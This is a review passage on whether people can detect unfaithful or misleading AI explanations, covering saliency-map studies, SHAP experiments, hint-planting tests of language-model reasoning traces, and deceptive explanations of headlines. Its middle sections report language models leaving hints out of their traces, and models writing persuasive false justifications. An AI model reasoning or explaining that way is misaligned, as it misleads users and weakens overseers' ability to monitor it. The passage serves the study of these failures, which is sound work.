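Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people without a warning. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to SmoothGrad and TCAV. Unwarned people who saw either of these explanations gave the flawed classifier a 3 and the sound one a 4, while those without explanations gave both a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it is closer to neutral than to a rejection. One-point differences between medians also deserve little weight here, since warned people without explanations rated the flawed classifier above the sound one.

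Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone has thought of, so it can't reveal a signal that nobody suspects. When the researchers scored a hand X-ray classifier that relied on tags using only ordinary medical concepts, such as particular joints, they could not distinguish its scores from those of a sound classifier.

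The warning did little for people who saw heat maps, possibly because the maps looked similar for classifiers that relied on the tag and those that didn't. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For tagged photographs of dogs, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. The maps highlight a tag because it stands out, whether or not the classifier uses it. Even an attentive person would struggle to use such maps to tell the two classifiers apart. The difference was larger for hand X-rays (0.66 against 0.53).

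Heat maps are also limited in a more basic way, because they can highlight a tag only in an image that has one, and an engineer who doesn't suspect tags has no reason to pick those images. A blurred background was even harder to detect, since the methods were poor at indicating it even when the researchers knew it was there.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the claim that such explanations are useless against unknown signals. It argues that some methods may reveal these signals, based on a computed comparison between the explanations of flawed and sound models. If so, the explanations contain some usable information, but a person might not notice it, especially without a sound model for comparison.

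### Data scientists who explain the problem away

In the cases so far, the explanation omitted or disguised the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked what happens when the problem is plainly visible. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools for explaining models. One tool was SHAP. The other displayed a type of model simple enough to plot directly, with a separate curve for each feature.

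The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. They then asked participants about each problem area and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

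| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| **Data from 1994 applied to the present** | 10 of 11 |
| **Too few examples to work out how to improve the model** | 8 of 11 |
| **False ages of 38** | 4 of 11 |
| **Education included twice, in different forms** | 3 of 11 |
| **Working hours grouped arbitrarily** | 3 of 11 |
| **One type of employer listed under three names** | 1 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was accurate, and the participant took it as evidence that high earnings at 38 were real rather than as a sign of a problem with the data.

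Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the tools' normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. These charts were therefore unfaithful, and many should have looked odd.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but not reliably less confident that the explanations were. They were also no more likely to voice suspicions about the tool and no less willing to deploy the model. People shown random highlights on photographs reacted similarly, doubting the program because they believed the highlights showed what it had used. One participant with a rearranged chart reasoned that college education, marriage and being white implied a high income, "which makes actual sense". The survey could have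 missed modest effects, since groups of about 100 give 80% power only for differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more.

Across both kinds of chart, about two-thirds of participants thought the model was ready to deploy. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on the axis meant for charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% could for the other charts. About half had no correct idea what the score meant.

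More experienced people read values off the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, which Kaur and colleagues see as a sign that experience protects against overtrust. Their analysis combined people who saw normal charts with people who saw rearranged ones, so it shows that experienced people were warier in general, but not that they were better at telling the two kinds of chart apart. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was also fairly weak, at −0.27. A participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw a rearranged chart and found no "red flags".

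A more recent result has the same ambiguity. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), AI experts' trust ratings averaged 4.21 when a persuasive explanation supported a wrong answer and 4.59 when there was no such attempt to mislead them. People less familiar with AI gave higher ratings in both cases. Only the 0.38 difference between the experts' two ratings could reflect discernment, and their generally low trust is just caution.

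Technical training can make people more likely to trust an explanation too much. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. The robots crossed a field of rolling boulders to fetch food, and all three did exactly the same things. Two described their actions in words, one with reasons and one without, while the third displayed the numbers it used to choose its actions. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, and people with an AI background were more prone to this. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, people with an AI background associated numbers with logical thinking even when they could not fully make sense of them. People without that background took the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

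### Doctors

Some of the most relevant tests come from medicine, where doctors make decisions with serious consequences in a subject they know well. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations. The biased predictions could have caused this drop by themselves, so it does not show that the explanations did harm. However, the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

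In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), He, Ying and colleagues gave eight hospital doctors deliberately faulty explanations without telling them the explanations were faulty. Four had one to three years of experience, and the rest had at least four. The doctors chose insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with a program's recommended dose, and finally with the recommendation and its explanation.

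The doctors' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without the recommendation, 1.01 with it, and 0.89 when a genuine explanation was added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically reliable. The doctors' confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 with the recommendation and 8.49 with the explanation. Some of the improvement could be due to practice, because the doctors saw the same cases in every condition and the conditions always came in the same order, at least a week apart.

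For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that factors appeared with the wrong effects on the dose. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled items was medically plausible. The explanations then helped less or did harm, especially for the junior doctors.

This result could mean that the doctors failed to notice nonsense, or that they noticed it and became less confident. The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so a doctor who became less sure after recognising an absurd explanation would appear to have been harmed by it. He and colleagues would need to report accuracy and confidence separately to show which happened. With four doctors in each group and ten cases, the difference between juniors and seniors is weak evidence at most.

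This does fit other evidence about experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones gained no significant benefit. Senior doctors may be less affected by bad explanations simply because they pay less attention to all explanations. The same paper mentions a 2021 study in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway, so experts' own accounts of how much an explanation influenced them may be unreliable.

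Expertise probably helps more when the advice itself is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice reduced correct answers from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, but only from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task. Both the tasks and the people differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the smaller drop in dermatology makes sense, because a dermatologist can check a diagnosis against the patient's skin. Only the six law students who could question the model had a similar way to check a summary against it.

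## Can readers tell when a language model's stated reasons are not its real ones?

People who use a chatbot usually have only its own account of why it gave an answer. Before researchers can test whether readers notice that an account is unfaithful, they have to establish that it is, and they can rarely do so from the text alone.

### Planting a hint

The usual method is to plant a hint in a question. Chen, Benton and colleagues used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 models that anyone can download. It has four steps:

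1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

If the model switched to B because of the professor but its trace discusses only chemistry, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

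Young collected 10,276 switched answers and found a higher rate of acknowledgement, about 70% overall. It ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the way of checking:

| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Acknowledged, first check | Acknowledged, second check |
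|---|---|---|
| **The model chose it in an earlier conversation** | 36% | 69% |
| **A Stanford professor believes it** | 54% | 97% |
| **Tags in the question list it as the answer** | 70% | 60% |
| **The automatic grader expects it** | 78% | 81% |
| **Someone got it from the answer key without permission** | 79% | 88% |

In the first check, another language model judged whether the trace relied on the hint. The second check counted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as one about what an expert believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The two checks differ by 43 points for the professor hint, presumably because many traces mention the professor and then appear to reach the same answer independently. A reader could notice the mention in such a trace and still misjudge how much the hint mattered.

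These percentages depend heavily on the hints and the judge. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the original figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model.

Many users never see the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries instead. Young found words related to the hints in about 88% of traces but only 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A short answer that gives no reasons isn't unfaithful, but someone who reads only the answer will seldom learn about the hint.

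### Later measurements

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, adding to each a plain statement that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in 51% of cases. The researchers searched the explanations for set phrases, so they may have missed some indirect mentions.

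Hints in ordinary use are often less obvious than these. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions along with evidence of a user's views. For example, they paired a question about a county's vote on resettling refugees with evidence that the user was conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an AI assistant looks something up.

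All 15 models, which included the large Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, were less likely to record a decision to suit the user when the evidence was raw material or came through a tool. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer matched the user's views without any such record:

unrecorded = matching answers × (1 − share of those with a record)

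If half the answers match and the trace records the decision in 40% of those, then matching answers with no record of the decision make up 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of all cases. Each question had only two sides, so some answers probably matched by coincidence, and in those cases there was no influence for the trace to record.

Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer gives mixed results. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models on over 9,000 cases. The models almost never mentioned hints unprompted, but when asked directly, they said they had noticed them. However, when Mehta required models to report hints, they also reported hints that did not exist, so a "yes" is weak evidence. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into three models' reasoning traces and asked the models why their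 answers had changed. For the most extreme insertions, over 90% of the replies did not mention the inserted text, and the models gave unrelated reasons instead. Asking about a particular influence may work better than asking "why?", but users can only do that if they already suspect the influence.

Unfaithful reasoning seems much rarer when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports rates from 13% for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the hint test, which counts only cases where something has already swayed the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that explanations generally help predict a model's behaviour, though about 7% of those from leading models were highly misleading.

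### Omission or invention

Critics of the hint test say it confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The essay *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a trace might leave the hint out because the sentences in a trace mostly help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint wouldn't help. On this view, the model may really do the chemistry in the trace, while the hint influences a close decision along the way.

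A switched answer doesn't prove that the hint influenced the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma from a question can change a model's output. Such sensitivity could explain some of the switches to the hinted answer but not most of them, because a model that changed its answer at random would often pick a different option.

Whether the trace omits a reason or invents one matters less to a reader who wants to know why the model chose B, because either gives a false impression. An omission may be harder to spot, because the remaining steps can be sensible and even correct. Someone who also saw the question might suspect the professor's influence, but the hint studies used software to judge the traces, so they don't show how often people would suspect it.

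Newer models may give readers less evidence to judge by. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's report that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing a trace. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measures of how far people can rely on traces, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of these measures, but none has published all five.

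### Fabricated reasons for song predictions

Spillner and colleagues made up the reasons in their 2023 Eurovision study, so they did not need to test whether the reasons were faithful. At first, ChatGPT's explanations drew on facts that a real program could have used, and the researchers worried that nobody would be able to tell they were fake. To make the explanations less convincing, they built each one around a random line of the song's lyrics.

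Participants guessed whether each of ten songs had come first or last, then saw the supposed program's predictions and could change their answers. The predictions were right half the time. With or without reasons, people switched on average in only 8% of the cases where the program disagreed with them, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. This left little room for the reasons to affect reliance. Slightly fewer people in the group shown reasons ever switched, but that group had also guessed better beforehand (70% right against 63%), and three of its members knew several of the songs. The difference is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone saw through the reasons.

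What people wrote afterwards is more useful. Twenty-three of them commented on how plausible the reasons were:

| Comment | People |
|---|---|
| **Plausible, or comparable to a person's reasons** | 12 |
| **Plausible, but the program had too little information** | 5 |
| **Plausible one by one, but contradictory together** | 1 |
| **Unsure** | 3 |
| **Not plausible** | 2 |

A few people thought the program had considered the melody or the instruments, which some of the paragraphs mentioned. According to Spillner and colleagues, nobody pointed out that the program had no access to the music. The contradictions that one person noticed appear only when someone compares several explanations.

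The researchers asked only whether the reasons were plausible, so some readers may have doubted that they were genuine without saying so. Most readers found the fabricated reasons plausible, but the experiment included no genuine ones for comparison, so it can't show whether readers would have found those more plausible.

### One at a time or side by side

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) compared deliberately false reasons with ordinary ones. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who used AI assistants to choose headlines. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 11 styles. In some styles the model explained its suggestion in the usual way, while in others the researchers had told it to give a false explanation. Another style offered only an assurance that the assistant had thought carefully, which is close to a placebic explanation.

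People first rated each response from 1 to 5 on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. Ratings averaged close to 4, and the style of response made no significant difference to any of the three (p = 0.60 for trust). When people then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, the styles differed clearly, with false explanations placed below ordinary ones but above the bare assurance.

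Ranking can reveal differences that ratings miss. Someone who trusts one response slightly more than another may give both a 4, but has to put one of them first in a ranking. Comparison also makes the judgement itself easier. In signal detection theory, a person with no bias towards either answer who judges equal numbers of two kinds of item one at a time will be right with probability

Φ(d′ / 2)

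where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. If the person sees one item of each kind side by side and picks between them, the probability is

Φ(d′ / √2)

With a d′ (sensitivity) of 1, an unbiased reader is right 69% of the time when judging explanations one at a time and 76% of the time when comparing two side by side. Readers can therefore do better side by side without being any more perceptive.

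Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may identify misleading replies when they can compare them but are poor at catching deception in a single reply. The experiment doesn't establish that people can identify misleading replies by comparison, because the researchers assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge is a key limitation. The hint tests give good reason to doubt that assumption. If both kinds of explanation were unfaithful, people could not have been separating faithful from unfaithful ones.

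Participants may have ranked the false explanations lower because they were worse explanations. The researchers had the model justify its headline with random examples in some of them, and several participants said that irrelevant information made a response less trustworthy. The headlines may also have affected the rankings, since the model wrote a new one for each style. Automatic scores of how closely the headlines matched the real ones followed roughly the same pattern as the rankings, although most of the differences between scores were not significant.

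The individual ratings are a better guide to everyday use, because people normally see one explanation at a time. If people noticed the false explanations, it hardly affected how they rated the assistant. This does not show that they trusted the false explanations as much as the others, because the researchers did not test for equivalence and most ratings were near the top of the scale.

### Which sentence mattered

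Levy and colleagues had a firmer basis for determining the right answer than the headline study, because they deleted sentences from reasoning traces and observed what the model wrote next. One of their questions used a trace about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, in which the model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The question offered four earlier sentences as possible causes. One gave the length of the sprints, but deleting it had no effect. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model wrote something else when that sentence was deleted.

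Participants also saw how the altered trace would continue, as a clue, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Scores still ranged only from 12% to 48%. The average of 29% is about four standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, so people did slightly better than chance. Scores did not reliably differ with scientific background, education, familiarity with reasoning traces or time spent per question, which averaged 52 seconds.

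The average combines two very different scores, 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on traces from Qwen3-32B. A score below 25% suggests that people's idea of how the trace worked led them away from the right sentence. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but Levy and colleagues report that this popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. With so few questions for each model, the difference between the models may partly reflect which sentences the researchers happened to select.

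People who chose the sentence about 60 metres made an understandable mistake, because the original problem also gave that figure and the model could still find it there after the deletion. A deletion test shows no effect for a sentence whose information is available elsewhere, even if the model normally uses that sentence. The low scores show that readers can't predict the effect of deleting one sentence, but they are weaker evidence that readers misunderstand the overall calculation.

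*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes two ways a trace can mislead. It can omit something that affected the answer, as in the hint tests, or its words can play a different role in the model's computation from the one they suggest to a reader. The experiment by Levy and colleagues concerns the second, since a reader could mistake "let me break this down" for filler and miss what it did.

Readers may already have some doubts about traces. In the study by Palod and colleagues, which mainly concerned wrong answers, people rated traces and trace summaries as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Layout also affects people's opinions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found that 50 readers preferred reasoning presented as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but were better at finding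 planted errors in plain step-by-step traces. That study did not test faithfulness, but it is another case of people preferring a format that helped them less.

### Asking readers outright

A direct test would ask people which explanations are faithful and compare their answers with the truth. A master's thesis by Aziz (2026), *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, attempts this. Eight people evaluated 100 posts that a program had classified for hate speech. They saw each post with four kinds of output:

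- the program's label alone
- an explanation written by a GPT model
- a GPT explanation written with knowledge of the program's label
- a GPT explanation written with the help of SHAP scores for the words in the post

The participants rated how plausible, faithful and trustworthy each explanation was. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness, and Aziz concludes that people could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

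That conclusion depends on a doubtful measure of the program's real reasons. The measure came from a collection of posts called HateXplain. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how annotators highlighted the text in these posts that justified their own decisions, but the program may have relied on quite different words. An explanation that matched the highlights would be plausible because it agreed with the annotators, but it could still be unfaithful to the program.

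The SHAP scores allow a better comparison because they gave GPT some information about what had influenced the program. Participants rated the explanations written with these scores as more faithful by about 0.17 points out of 5. They may have detected a slight difference in faithfulness, or they may have been impressed by more specific or technical explanations, as many people were by irrelevant neuroscience. With only eight participants, the result is weak evidence about readers in general.

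Some researchers assume that readers can tell. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of reasoning traces for testing methods of detecting unfaithfulness, asks labellers to read a question, a trace and an answer and decide whether the trace reflects the model's real reasoning. In its instructions, the signs of an unfaithful trace include contradictions, missing steps and justification after the fact. A labeller following these instructions would have no reason to reject a smooth trace that left out a hint that decided the answer. Software trained on such labels might mainly learn what looks unfaithful to people.

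People do agree about mismatches that are visible in the text. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), eight annotators judged whether a model's final answer was consistent with the reasoning before it, with three annotators per example, and they agreed strongly. If the reasoning supports B and the model answers C, a reader can see the problem without knowing how the model works internally. This check is useful, but it would not catch a fabricated argument that supports C.

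*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes material that would suit a better experiment. The same model either solves a mathematics problem or is given the correct answer and told to justify it. Researchers keep only the solutions that reach the correct answer, so a reader can't use the answer as a clue. Statistical tests on seven models found differences between the two kinds of text or the processing behind them, though the differences were weakest in models trained to imitate a reasoning model.

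Researchers could show people these pairs without the instruction and ask which text the model wrote after receiving the answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The solved versions might not all be faithful, since a model could recall the answer to a familiar problem before writing out a solution. But the researchers would know which texts the model wrote after being given the answer, while Sharma and colleagues could not know this about their headline explanations.

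## Do explanations of wrong answers give the error away?

Researchers can seldom be sure whether an explanation is faithful, but they can look up the answer to an exam question. Many therefore measure whether explanations help people reject wrong answers instead. This is also what most users care about, since they lose money or marks when an answer is wrong, however the system reached it.

Rejecting wrong answers is a separate skill from spotting unfaithful explanations, because a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation and a right answer with an unfaithful one, as the husky and addition examples showed.

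An explanation can expose an error if it contains a visible mistake or makes the answer easier to check. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people could partly tell right predictions from wrong ones, but that explanations did not significantly change this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people accepted wrong answers to hard mazes less often when the program highlighted its path. Checking a highlighted path is much quicker than solving a hard maze, but few explanations make checking so easy.

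### Exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on 125 people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. Each person saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. A language model had answered four correctly and four wrongly. People said whether they thought each answer was correct, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each wrong judgement.

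The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A model wrote these arguments from the problem and the answer alone, so they were fabricated.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
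|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| **Reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| **Argument for** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The last column pools each group's judgements, counting accepted right answers as hits and accepted wrong answers as false alarms. Every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, so no explanation reliably revealed the errors.

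People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with the trace and with the two-sided arguments. A d′ of 0.57 means that a person who saw a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 66% of the time, compared with 54% for a d′ of 0.16. People who saw the trace were more willing to accept answers in general. They accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% both for people who saw two-sided arguments and for people who saw only the answers.

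Whether the trace or the two-sided arguments work better depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Suppose the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. People with the trace would then judge 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for people with two-sided arguments. People with two-sided arguments would still accept fewer wrong answers, which matters more if one wrong answer can do serious damage.

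### Are two-sided arguments the only ones that help?

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided arguments were persuasive without being informative. They say only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group without explanations, but the group with summaries also did both. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so it didn't persuade people indiscriminately.

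The researchers also ran a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.032), but they were almost the same with the trace as with two-sided arguments (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93). So if the regression is evidence that two-sided arguments help, it is about equally strong evidence that traces help.

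Even the benefit of two-sided arguments is uncertain. In a simple comparison, participants who saw them judged correctly 7.3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the answer, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Each d′ in the table has a standard error of at least 0.18, so none of the differences between them is reliable. Half of the judgements in each group were about the same four problems, two of which the model had answered wrongly. The results for wrong answers therefore depend heavily on how convincing the explanations of those two were.

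The clearest difference was between one-sided and two-sided arguments. In the regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high when people read only the case in favour as when they read both sides (p = 0.017). This makes sense because a model asked to defend an answer will do so even when it is wrong, and the reader gets no hint of the error.

An argument against an answer could help readers judge it even if they can't solve the problem themselves. In one example, the model argued against its own correct solution of an integral by listing mistakes someone might make, such as taking an even function for an odd one, but it did not point to an actual mistake. If objections to wrong answers tend to be more specific, readers could learn to spot wrong answers by how specific the objections are, without understanding the mathematics.

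The results also varied with whether people said they knew the answer. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, 58.9% of judgements were correct with the trace, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may be low partly by chance, which would exaggerate the benefit of the trace and the arguments. People who said they knew the answer did worse with two-sided arguments (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%). They may have rejected right answers because of the arguments against them, although this comparison rests on few judgements.

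The trace seems to have affected people's judgments mainly through whether they found it convincing. When people said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 11 of 49. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Palod and colleagues report. But people called the trace helpful for 51% of wrong answers and 62% of right ones, so its perceived helpfulness was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. People also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

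People who found two-sided arguments helpful tended to judge answers better. They accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for traces that people called helpful. This is the study's best evidence for the two-sided format, though the gap could still be due to chance.

### Convincing explanations of false headlines

A one-sided explanation may also be more convincing than a verdict alone. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,192 Americans. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdicts, and others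 also saw explanations.

The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, write the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They called an explanation honest if it supported the right verdict and deceptive if it supported the wrong one. In both cases GPT-3 was justifying a verdict it had been given, so neither kind of explanation reported how the system had reached its verdict. The experiment tests whether people can recognize a bad argument, not whether they can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

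A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, the paper reports that a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. The last two figures may be the regression's interaction terms, which measure how effects on true headlines differ from those on false ones. If so, the explanation lowered belief in true headlines by only a further 0.40 points. On either reading, explanations made people worse at judging headlines when the verdict was wrong.

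Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), the published version of the study, puts this result in its title. But ratings may have had less room to change after honest explanations. Someone who correctly suspects that a headline is false and rates it 2 can lower that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but can raise it by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, deceptive explanations would change them more even if the two kinds were equally convincing.

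Explanations made no reliable difference for trivia, where wrong verdicts alone already had a large effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about matters they care little about. At least one trivia item also seems to have its labels reversed. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone convinced by this explanation was right.

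### Spotting bad logic

Deceptive explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines when the reasons did not support the verdict. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name. The researchers classed the explanation as logically invalid because the headline could be false even if everything in the explanation were true. Invalid logic lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points (p = 0.02), roughly as much as adding an explanation had raised it. The effects on true headlines and on false trivia were not significant.

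In Danry and colleagues' study, someone who rejected every logically invalid explanation would have been no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers deliberately made invalid explanations about equally common among the honest and deceptive ones, so this person would have rejected about as many of each. For example, one honest explanation supported a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland by noting only that he had been in Poland in March, which is invalid. This is a difficulty for the researchers' conclusion that teaching people logic could protect them from deceptive explanations.

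Some of the valid explanations also do little more than repeat the claim. The explanation of a headline about Elon Musk offering to buy and delete Facebook repeated that he had offered to buy Facebook. A circular argument is logically valid, since its conclusion must be true if its premise is, but it gives the reader no independent reason to believe either. Readers can use logic to tell that a conclusion doesn't follow, but they have to know or look up the facts to catch a false premise.

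### Right and wrong explanations of bird identifications

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. Cabitza and Natali (2024) gave people correct advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations, and found that the explanations influenced them. They called this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI). To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer, researchers need to test right and wrong answers, each with right and wrong explanations.

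In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) did this with 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds. Based on a short test, 83 were classed as experts and 53 as non-experts. For each of 12 photographs, participants identified the bird, saw a program's identification with an explanation, and then answered again. The program identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and in each group three explanations were correct and three were incorrect.

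Some people saw a written description of the bird's features, and others saw the three photographs that were most similar by the program's measurements. The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the species that the program had named, so a "correct" explanation of a wrong answer supported the error.

Experts who saw photographs did better when the explanation was incorrect. When they had identified the bird correctly and the program contradicted them, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the species the program named, but only 29% of the time if they did. Written descriptions had no such effect, perhaps because a short list of colours fits many species.

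The mismatched photographs may have helped partly by showing the right answer. For one Tennessee warbler, the program answered "orange-crowned warbler" but showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. According to Morrison and colleagues, when the identification was wrong and the photographs didn't match it, the photographs fitted the actual bird in about 60% of cases. An expert who compared them with the bird on the screen could see that the program's answer was suspect.

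These "incorrect" photographs also came from the program's actual comparison of images, so they may have accurately shown which images the program treated as similar, even though they didn't support its answer. If the researchers had instead chosen three photographs of orange-crowned warblers, the explanation would have counted as correct, but it would have hidden the most useful clue that something had gone wrong.

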